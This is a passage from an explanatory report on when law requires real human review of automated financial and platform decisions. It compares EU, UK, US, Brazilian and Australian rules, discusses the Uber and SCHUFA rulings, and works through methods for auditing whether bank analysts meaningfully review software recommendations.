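The list leaves out some of the most common harms in financial screening, such as blocking a payment from an existing account or freezing the account for a few days. It also leaves out reports to the authorities and alerts that software closes by itself. An individual customer in the EU whose account is frozen must rely on Article 22 and show that the effect was significant.

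### Loans and platform work

Two EU directives add rules for borrowers and platform workers. A directive binds member states, which must pass their own laws to carry it out. If a government is late in passing those laws, people usually cannot enforce the directive against a private company.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive required national rules on automated credit checks to apply from 20 November 2026. An applicant has the right to ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, state their view, and have the lender review the decision. This right applies whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made *solely* by automated means. A lender therefore cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the score. The lender must also tell rejected applicants that they have this right.

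The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, including the self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. This is the clearest requirement in EU law for human review before a decision takes effect, and it has no exception for suspected fraud. Suspension can be as serious for a worker as losing a bank account. VinciWorks' *A computer cut off their income* describes the case of the Uber drivers that led to the Dutch regulator's fine of almost €825 million.

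The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The directive also requires platforms to give the staff who oversee their systems the training and authority to override automated decisions. It protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so, while an analyst at the caterer's bank has no comparable protection.

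A platform can still use software to detect a stolen account or a faked delivery. Critics can object that requiring human review may let a thief keep working, or keep taking passengers' money, until an employee has read the file. A platform could reduce that risk by holding a suspicious payment for a few hours, although a long enough hold might count as an equivalent harm.

### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

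The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its strictest requirements apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, several of which are forms of financial screening. The list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, software that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, and software that employers and platforms use to monitor workers or end their contracts.

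In the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, the entry on creditworthiness excludes AI systems that detect financial fraud, and no entry covers a private bank's money-laundering checks. A model a bank uses to refuse a loan is therefore high-risk, but one that blocks the same customer's payments is not. The Act would not require human oversight of the software that closed the caterer's account.

The exception may exist because a fraud model must act within seconds and change as fast as criminals do, whereas lenders can usually wait. But this reasoning supports lighter rules for blocking a payment better than for lasting consequences, such as closing an account or recording someone as a fraudster. The Act bases the exception on the software's purpose, so it can cover both.

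Even for high-risk systems, the Act does not require a person to approve each decision. Article 14 requires developers to build systems that people can oversee effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank could meet the requirement with a human on the loop. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

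Simple software may fall outside the EU AI Act. The Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Australia's Robodebt formula would probably not have counted as AI. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't depend on whether software counts as AI, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data.

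The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments postponed them, and the Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The amendments took effect in July, and the new date for the uses described here is 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 in any case.

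### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The same effort to simplify EU digital law could also change the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which the law firm Steptoe expected to significantly change the EU's approach to automated decisions.

The Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which software may decide alone. It also proposed widening the contract exception, so that a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, a lender with enough staff to review its applications has difficulty claiming that automation is necessary, but the proposal would make staffing irrelevant.

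Customers would keep the right to ask for human review afterwards, so the change would mainly move review from before the decision to after it. Supporters can point out that lenders already approve small loans in seconds, that customers like this, and that the present wording leaves lenders unsure whether it is legal. The risk is that few rejected customers will ask for a review. The EU's data protection authorities did not reject the change outright, but they wanted it clarified to make it meaningful and legally sound, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

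National governments first took out the change to Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise text from early 2026 that appeared to leave the article's structure alone. But the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, again contained amendments to the article. It restored the opening words about a right not to be subject to automated decisions and kept the right to human intervention.

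The preamble of the May draft, however, still contained the Commission's main idea. It stated that a firm may automate a decision that a person could also take, but should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The firm would therefore have to compare automated methods only with each other, not with an employee doing the job. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a later version dated 22 June, kept this passage. A preamble does not create rights or duties by itself, but courts use it to interpret the articles, so the passage could determine the outcome of cases in which a bank argues that automation was necessary.

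The governments' ambassadors failed to agree on a text on 7 October but succeeded on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), though their known objections concerned other parts of the package, such as trade secrets and cookies. The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expects a position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate a final law only after that, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 deadline that its heads of government set in March. Until a new law takes effect, the present Article 22 applies in full.

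### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including its ban on most solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the ban with rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. UK firms may now let software make significant decisions in most circumstances, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

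The ICO's draft guidance notes that the rules can cover an automatic account freeze. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

The bank in Leeds could therefore lawfully let its software close the caterer's account, and she could then demand that a person review the decision. She has a better chance than most because she knows something is wrong and has a lost booking to prove it. The Act does not require the reviewer to call her or ask the data company about its records. It also gives her no right to use the account while she waits.

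In some cases the UK still requires a person to be involved from the start. Software alone may not make a significant decision from sensitive data without explicit consent or a law that meets strict conditions. Firms also need a legal ground for using personal data, and the 2025 Act created a new one, called recognised legitimate interests, for purposes that include detecting and preventing crime. A firm that uses this ground does not have to weigh its own interests against the customer's, but it may not leave significant decisions to software alone. Banks can avoid this restriction by relying on another ground, such as a legal obligation, so the caterer would have to know which ground her bank had chosen to tell whether the restriction applied.

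Parliament made separate rules for benefit claimants in the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, which became law that December. The Department for Work and Pensions can now require banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the owner may not qualify. One sign is savings above £16,000, the limit for Universal Credit, which is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Banks must report the matches but may not pass on details of what claimants buy.

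The government promised that a person would always make the decision on a claimant's benefit, and that a match would only prompt an enquiry. Caution is justified because some money, including certain compensation payments, does not count towards the £16,000 limit. The Act also provides for an independent person to review how the department uses the power. HMRC's child benefit scheme, in which an employee acted on every suspension, shows why the promise of a human decision needs detail.

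### The United States

No general US law gives people the right to have a person review an automated decision. In some areas, federal law instead entitles customers to reasons for a decision and a way to correct records. It protects benefit claimants more strongly than bank customers.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The law has no exception for complicated software, so a lender cannot simply say that the model gave a low score. The reasons may help the applicant find an error, but the lender does not have to reconsider.

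Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a firm that refuses someone because of a consumer report must name the agency that supplied it. The person can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate and to correct or delete what it cannot verify. The Act also covers agencies that report on people's past bank accounts, which many banks check before opening a new account.

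For an American caterer, this might be more useful than a human reviewer at the bank. She would learn the name of the data company and could make it separate her record from that of the person who shares her name. But the Act applies only if the score counts as a consumer report, and some companies that sell identity and fraud data say their products do not. The investigation doesn't have to involve a person, and the bank doesn't have to reopen the account after the record is corrected.

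A bank's contract usually lets it close a deposit account at will. An August 2025 executive order against closing accounts on political or religious grounds called for "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses" of customers. Software can analyse customers individually, so the order does not require a human reviewer.

Different rules apply when a government agency wants to stop a benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that the state must hold a hearing before it ends welfare payments, because people without other income cannot wait for a later appeal. The recipient must be able to speak to an impartial decision-maker and challenge the evidence. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court decided that a hearing after payments stop was enough for disability benefits, which do not depend on financial need. It weighed the harm to the person, the risk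 of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government. A bank or a legislator could weigh the same factors when choosing which decisions to review in advance.

Under the federal Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, federal agencies that compare databases to check benefits may not normally cut or stop a payment until they have independently verified the result. They must also notify the person and allow time, often 30 days, for a reply. For income, verification includes confirming the amount and the period in which the person actually had it. An agency that followed this rule could not have relied on income averaging, as Australia did. The Act covers matches that involve federal records, so it did not prevent Michigan from comparing claims with the wage reports that employers sent to the state.

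Some states have gone further than federal law. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with regulations under California's privacy law by 1 January 2027. These decisions include providing or refusing financial services and hiring, suspending or dismissing workers. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. To fall outside them, a business needs someone who knows how to interpret the output, examines it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

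Californians can generally opt out of automated decisions of this kind, but a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the result. This exception gives firms a reason to set up real appeals, since handling many customers entirely by hand would cost more. The protection is weaker for bank customers because the privacy law exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers, including most of what a bank holds on its account holders. A California delivery driver suspended by an app is therefore more likely to benefit than a customer whose bank account is closed.

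### Brazil and Australia

Brazil's data protection law, in force since September 2020, lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including those that determine their credit profile, but it does not require a person to carry out the review. Congress passed such a requirement, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it in 2019, arguing that it would harm start-ups and interfere with credit risk analysis. A Brazilian lender may therefore answer a request by running the case through software again. If the first decision relied on a wrong record and the software uses that record again, it will probably reach the same result.

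Australia has not created a general right to human review since Robodebt. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make. These disclosures may help journalists and regulators find systems worth investigating, but a claimant will not learn from them whether a person reviewed her debt.

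### The rules compared

The table lists when each rule brings in a person. "Before" means before the decision takes effect.

| Rule | Decisions covered | When a person must act | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about individuals | Before, unless an exception applies; on request under the contract and consent exceptions | In force since May 2018; changes under negotiation |
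| EU: Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76(5) | Accepting, refusing or dropping a customer; one-off transactions; level of checks | Before | 10 July 2027 |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | On request | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| EU: Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or ending a worker's account | Before, with a further review on request | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
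| EU: AI Act | Credit scoring, public benefits and management of workers, but not fraud detection | Oversight of the system, not of each decision | 2 December 2027 |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions about individuals | On request; before, for most uses of sensitive data or if the firm relies on the new crime-prevention ground | 5 February 2026 |
| UK: Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 | Benefit decisions that follow a bank's match | Before, by government promise | Law since December 2025 |
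| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit refusals | Never; the applicant gets reasons | In force |
| US: Fair Credit Reporting Act | Errors in consumer reports | Never; the agency must investigate disputes | In force |
| US: *Goldberg v. Kelly* | Ending welfare payments | Before, at a hearing | Since 1970 |
| US: Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act | Cuts to benefits after a match with federal records | Before, though the Act requires verification and does not specify a person | Law since 1988 |
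| California: privacy regulations | Significant decisions, with most bank customer data exempt | On request, through an opt-out or an appeal | 1 January 2027 |
| Brazil: data protection law, Article 20 | Solely automated decisions that affect a person's interests | Never; the review on request can be automated | September 2020 |
| Australia: Privacy Act | Significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make | Never; organisations must disclose the practice | 10 December 2026 |

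## When does a person's involvement count as real review?

Many rules on automated decisions apply only if no person was really involved, so a firm can try to avoid them by employing somebody to approve what the software recommends. In the UK, the caterer can demand a human review only if her bank's software closed the account alone. If an analyst who spends two minutes on each closure counts as a reviewer, the bank doesn't have to review her case again. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which say that firms cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement". Courts and regulators have since had to decide what counts as real review.

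### When the score is already the decision

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

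The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Software calculated the score without human help, so the question was whether a score could itself be a decision that significantly affects someone. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU therefore held that the score played "a determining role" and counted as the decision. This made SCHUFA's scoring illegal unless an exception in Article 22 covered it.

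The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The lender could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The caterer's bank is in the same position as the lender.

Having an employee take the final step may therefore not be enough. If the lender's staff refuse almost everyone with a low score, the agency has already made the automated decision. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. An agency whose clients often lend to people with low scores could argue that its scores do not determine the outcome. The CJEU did not say what percentage of refusals would be too high, and UK courts do not have to follow the ruling, which came after Brexit.

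Article 22 does not expressly require a human reviewer for decisions that national law authorises, but the CJEU read the GDPR's preamble as giving people at least the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the result.

### Uber's risk team

Unlike SCHUFA, Uber could point to employees who looked at individual cases. It had permanently closed the accounts of three drivers in the UK and one in Portugal for alleged fraud. The drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam with support from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data.

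Uber's software searched for fraud using dozens of rules. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's findings. A lower court accepted this defence in 2021.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding, ruling that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, reports that the reviewers worked in Krakow and that Uber gave no examples or figures of cases in which they had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. Uber also had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear, according to an account in the AI Incident Database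 that takes the drivers' side.

The judges found that Uber had not shown what difference the staff in Krakow made, not that the staff had ignored the files. A firm with diligent reviewers but no records could lose for the same reason.

The fourth driver lost because Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and nobody disputed this. The court considered it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview is better evidence of human review than a protocol because it gives the driver a chance to provide information the software lacked, but it does not prove that his answers could have changed the outcome.

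Because he lost on this point, he also got no explanation. The court ordered Uber to tell the other three which factors its software had considered and roughly how much weight each carried, and ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. But it limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, criticised that limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's regulator had granted a similar request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

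In October 2023 Uber incurred a €584,000 penalty for failing to comply with the ruling, according to Eurofound (2023), the EU agency that studies working conditions.

On the same day as the Uber ruling, the court decided a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists the calculation of "fraud probability scores" among the activities that the court treated as automated decisions. So the Dutch judges accepted, eight months before the CJEU did, that a score can be a decision.

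### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions that it found no person had reviewed. The French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme had complained to France's regulator, the CNIL, in June 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and added to the complaint in September 2021. The Dutch regulator took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

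The regulator examined what Uber did between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed them when customer ratings were too low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

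Uber disputes part of this, according to Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never closed accounts permanently without human review, and that its policies let drivers dispute a suspension. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

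Nobody outside the case can calculate the fine per driver, because the regulator has not published the total number of drivers. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million each, but the 126 exclude drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud and anyone from the other years.

The GDPR caps fines of this kind at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The regulator based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover, although the conduct ended in 2022. That turnover was about €44.5 billion, so the cap was about €1.78 billion. The fine was about 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the maximum, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The published summary does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers.

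Uber has appealed, so a court may reduce or cancel the penalty. It is also still contesting two earlier Dutch fines that arose from the same drivers' complaint. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, nearly 40% of the total value of announced GDPR fines has been annulled or is under challenge. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers, is preparing a claim for compensation.

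The findings on temporary suspensions matter most to banks. The regulator accepted that being temporarily unable to work has a significant effect on a driver, and a customer who cannot access her salary could make a similar argument. Unlike Uber, a bank could reply that anti-money-laundering law required the freeze.

### What Hamburg punished

Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain credit card refusals to applicants who asked. Here too, software had decided alone, but the commissioner's announcement, HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), does not describe the automated refusals themselves as unlawful.

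The company accepted the fine, which was considerably lower because it had cooperated and improved its procedures. Berlin's regulator had fined a bank €300,000 for a similar failure over one customer's credit card application, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* on the city's website.

A firm can meet the duty to explain without any human reviewers, as long as it can say why the software refused someone. The duty also suggests a quick way to check reviewers, because an analyst who cannot tell an ombudsman why he approved a closure probably did not know when he approved it.

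### Testing one bank analyst

Two regulators have described in some detail what real review requires. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and published the final version that July. The ICO, its UK counterpart, added criteria to its draft guidance in March 2026. Neither document binds a court. The Dutch regulator calls its guidance educational and warns against using it as a checklist.

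Suppose the caterer's bank now makes one analyst approve the 4,000 closures its software recommends each month. He works 150 hours a month. For each closure he sees the customer's name, a risk score in red and two buttons, "close" and "keep".

The analyst can press "keep", so he formally has the authority to overrule the software. Both regulators ask for more. The Dutch regulator wants firms to check whether reviewers feel free to disagree, and describes an employment service in Poland where they did not. A trainer there warned staff that the ministry would check any correction and that they would have to explain it. Staff rarely corrected the algorithm. The bank's analyst passes this test only if he can keep an account open without risking his job if the customer later turns out to be a launderer. He should also be able to correct the record. If he keeps the caterer's account open but cannot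 report the merged identity, the software may flag her again next month.

The reviewer's screen shows too little information for him to tell whether a score of 91 came from the customer's transactions or somebody else's. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects reviewers to be able to consider facts that the algorithm ignored, and sometimes to contact the person. In one of its examples, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount look like fraud, but a human reader would recognise the typing error. The authority also suggests replacing a red score with a more neutral display, because red implies guilt before the reviewer has read anything.

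The ICO uses narrower wording, asking the reviewer to take account of the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". An analyst who carefully read the merged record would meet this criterion and still close the caterer's account, because the record would confirm the score. He would find the mistake only by comparing dates of birth or calling her. The ICO calls its criteria non-exhaustive, so it could still ask for such checks in its final guidance.

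A competent analyst must know how to judge a suspicious account without the software, how the software reaches its results, and where it fails. An analyst trained to recognise money laundering may not know that the data company matches people by name. The bank should also tell analysts how often the software is wrong, because someone who knows that most alerts concern innocent people will read a high score differently from someone who has heard only that the system is excellent. When one person cannot understand both the customers and the model, the Dutch regulator suggests using a team.

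The easiest way for an outsider to test whether a review is real is to look at the time available for it. The analyst has 9,000 minutes a month for 4,000 closures, or two and a quarter minutes each. If it took 20 minutes to open the file, compare identities, telephone the customer and write down a reason, the bank would need about nine analysts. The Dutch regulator sets no minimum time, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it treats a daily quota as a warning sign.

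The ICO also requires the review to come before the decision takes effect, and to happen in every case. If the software closed accounts overnight and the analyst checked them in the morning, the closures would still be solely automated. If he checked only one in ten beforehand, the other nine would still be solely automated.

Some software may fall outside the ICO's rules altogether, because under the draft a system that merely applies a rule a person has already set does not make a separate decision. The draft's example is a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. A bank that closed accounts by a fixed rule might try to use this argument, but it should fail in the caterer's case because the score is an evaluation of her as a person. The Amsterdam judges found that Uber had profiled its drivers, even though its software also relied on rules.

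The remaining test is whether the analyst ever changes an outcome and whether the bank can prove it. The ICO wants firms to record how a person was involved. The Dutch regulator has applied the same standard to the country's tax authority, the Belastingdienst. The authority's response acknowledges the regulator's concern that meaningful human intervention was sometimes missing, or that the authority could not yet demonstrate it. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewer rejects.

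### What a low override rate means

Suppose the analyst rejects 36 of the 4,000 closures, or 0.9%. He may be approving almost everything unread, or the software may be so good that there is little to reject. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones the analyst catches and *w* the share of correct ones he overturns by mistake, then

override rate = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*w*.

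The bank can observe the rate on the left but none of the three quantities on the right. Two hypothetical banks whose analysts never overturn a correct closure can therefore report the same rate even if those quantities differ.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended closures | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 1,200 |
| Share of wrong recommendations the analyst catches | 90% | 3% |
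| Overrides | 36 | 36 |
| Innocent customers who lose accounts | 4 | 1,164 |

The Dutch regulator therefore treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. A legal minimum rate would make matters worse, because Bank B's analyst could meet it by overturning closures at random. A high rate doesn't prove that the review is good either, since reviewers may distrust sound advice, as the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did.

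An auditor can tell the two banks apart by investigating a random sample of 20 closures that the analyst approved at each. About 29% of Bank B's approved closures are wrong, so its sample would contain about six mistakes, and the chance of finding none is about one in 1,000. At Bank A, the chance of finding any is about 2%. At half an hour a file, each audit takes ten hours. The auditor must look beyond the data the analyst saw, and even then may never learn whether suspected laundering took place.

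Planted cases avoid that difficulty because the auditor knows the answer in advance. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this mystery shopping. The auditor adds 50 invented files with deliberate errors to the queue, such as a match between a customer and a suspect with different dates of birth. Bank A's analyst should catch about 45 and Bank B's one or two. The result is misleading if staff can recognise the invented customers, or if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

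An auditor can also have the analyst judge some real cases before seeing the software's recommendation, then compare those judgments with his decisions on similar cases where he saw it first. If he closes 70% of the accounts on his own but 99% when the software recommends closure, he is probably relying mostly on the recommendation. The auditor can mix in accounts that the software did not flag, so that the analyst cannot assume every file is suspicious.

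The auditor can also check logs to see whether the analyst opened the customer's file before pressing the button and whether he made any telephone calls. Another check is to look at months when the software got worse, for example after the bank changed data suppliers. If the software's error rate rose from 1% to 10%, an analyst who catches 90% of mistakes would go from overriding 0.9% of decisions to overriding 9%, while one who catches 3% would still override less than half a percent.

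Such checks can discourage reviewers from disagreeing, as the Polish warning did. The Dutch regulator's answer is to assess the quality of reviewers' decisions without punishing them for a single mistake, and to tell them how accurate they have been.

European law does not yet reliably distinguish Bank A from Bank B. Both close the account in 99.1% of the cases where the software recommends it. If the recommendation came from an outside company's score, a court that looked only at how often each bank followed it could treat the score as the decision at both banks, even though Bank A's analyst catches nine in ten mistakes. The CJEU has not ruled on a lender that investigates every case and usually agrees with the score. Until it does, a bank like A has good reason to keep its audit results.

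## What arrangements lie between full automation and full review?

A bank that proves its reviewers are good still has to pay for their time. In the example of a bank with a million customers, careful review of every alert takes more than 10,000 hours, but if the software closes every flagged account, 19,980 innocent people lose their accounts. The arrangements between these extremes use a person for only some cases or at only one stage. The bank remains liable to its customers under all of them, but they differ in which employee has to explain a mistake.

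### Software may clear people, but only a person may penalise them

In one arrangement, software can approve a payment or close an alert on its own, but it cannot refuse a payment or freeze or close an account. It must pass those cases to an employee, who decides.

The Dutch data protection regulator accepts this division of work. In advice from October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) said that public bodies may use software to select risky cases without a specific law, provided that a person then meaningfully assesses whether any consequences should follow. In a letter to the tax authority the next year, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) added that selection must not automatically have other significant consequences. That seems to rule out holding back someone's refund just because the software selected their file.

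This can greatly reduce the time spent on review. Suppose the bank lets its software close the 10,000 alerts with the lowest scores, and 30 of those alerts concern launderers. Reviewers then need about 5,500 hours for the rest. If they are as accurate as the careful reviewer in the earlier example, 1,001 innocent people lose their accounts, about half as many as under full review, because no reviewer can misjudge the people the software cleared. But 27 more launderers keep their accounts.

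These figures depend on the low scores being reliable, and nobody reads the alerts that would test whether they are. A manager who wants to save money can raise the cut-off, much as TD Bank's executives removed monitoring rules. The reviewer is responsible for wrong penalties, but only the manager can be held responsible for criminals the software missed.

Unfair selection is also hard for a reviewer to detect. If software picks one group for checks too often, each penalty may be correct while the group receives more penalties than others who break the same rules. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, acknowledged the regulator's concern that it did not regularly check whether its selection software discriminated.

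Banks in the EU will be able to use this arrangement only in part, because from July 2027 a person will have to be involved in accepting a customer as well as in refusing one.

### A short hold while a person decides

A bank can also let software briefly stop a payment or restrict an account, and leave any lasting action to an employee. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI's main value against fraud is to detect uncertainty early and slow risky payments, so that people have time to judge them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia published the paper, but the views are the researchers' own.

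The argument rests on how fast fraud has become. An email scam used to take two or three days to result in a transfer. Fraudsters who use AI to imitate an executive's face or voice often finish within 90 minutes, and sometimes within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. A more accurate model is little help if the money has gone before anyone reads the alert. Recovery is also getting harder. In an industry survey, 22% of organisations recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% in 2023.

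One proposed system uses software to compare each payment's size, payee and timing with the customer's history and mark it green, yellow or red. For a yellow or red payment, an employee must call the person who requested it, using a number already on file, and record the result before releasing the money. The call adds about three minutes. A large legitimate payment that used to clear in a few minutes might take 15 to 20.

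The researchers also list actions that a bank should never automate, such as overriding a fraud block without a recorded reason and approval. That rule would have hindered the TD employees who unblocked cards for bribes.

Staff need time to make these calls, and the researchers expect AI to free up that time. In their hypothetical example, a regional bank gets 800 alerts a day, each taking 15 minutes. An AI assistant summarises cases and closes the obvious false alerts, which halves the number left for staff and cuts the time for each to nine minutes. The daily work falls from 200 hours to about 60. But their source for the halving is a software vendor's article about computer security logs. They also warn that costs in fraud departments often rise by 10% to 15% in the first six to 12 months, partly because false alerts increase at first.

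The researchers cite the UK as evidence that delay works. Cases of fraud in which victims are tricked into making a payment fell by 20% there in 2024, and losses fell by 2%. Banks had been investing in ways to interrupt such payments, but they had also improved detection, so it is unclear from these figures how much the delays contributed.

The proposal suits payments where the account holder is the likely victim. If she is the suspect, a phone call may warn a criminal, and staff may be unable to tell an innocent customer why her money is on hold.

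A hold also stays short only if the bank has enough staff. If the million-customer bank's 20,930 alerts arrive evenly over 250 working days, it receives about 84 a day. An analyst who works seven hours a day and spends half an hour on each file can finish 14, so the bank needs six analysts. With five, the backlog grows by 14 files a day, and after ten weeks a newly flagged customer waits about two weeks. The bank has to decide in advance what happens when a hold reaches its time limit before anyone has reviewed the file, because criminals benefit from the backlog if the hold lapses, and the software has in effect made a lasting decision alone if it continues.

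Published data on suspensions are poor. In the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), the middle half of the 34 firms surveyed suspended between 0.1% and 2.3% of personal accounts in a year. The FCA called the data preliminary because some firms counted customers and others counted accounts. It expects firms to investigate suspicions "in a reasonable timeframe" but does not specify a number of days.

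The Dutch regulator considers that even a temporary hold can be unlawful, and its fine against Uber covered temporary suspensions. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have looked at the decisions first, according to PPC Land. A bank takes less legal risk by holding one payment for an hour than by blocking a customer's whole account for a week, and it lowers the risk further if a named employee has to decide before the hold expires.

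### Review only on appeal

Human review takes the least staff time when the software closes accounts and a person reviews only the closures that customers appeal. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of the 19,980 innocent customers appeals and 90% of those appeals succeed. Then 3,996 people appeal, 3,596 get their accounts back, and the other 16,384 innocent customers do not. If a careful reviewer had seen every case before closure, 1,998 innocent customers would have lost their accounts.

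If launderers appeal at the same rate, the bank reviews 4,186 cases in about 2,100 hours, roughly 8,400 fewer than full review takes. It also stops 76 more launderers than full review does, because most of them never get to persuade a reviewer. Full review therefore takes about 35 minutes of extra work for each additional innocent customer it protects.

If *a* is the share of innocent customers who appeal and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed, the share who stay without an account is

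1 − *as*.

Better reviewers help little when *a* is small. In the example, perfect reviewers would restore only 400 more accounts, while doubling the number of appeals would restore another 3,596. Everyone who wins an appeal has also gone without the account while waiting.

Appeal rates vary widely. The best data come from American health insurance, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. In 2024 they wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their representatives appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. Among the largest insurers, the share of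 refusals appealed ranged from 1.6% to 19.9%.

These patients have an advantage over bank customers because a doctor has ordered the treatment and can supply missing records. Appeals also succeed less often elsewhere. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports success rates between 43% and 67% in three insurance markets.

The UK ombudsman's figure, fewer than one complaint for every 100 customers dropped over financial crime, understates how many objected, because some people complain only to the bank.

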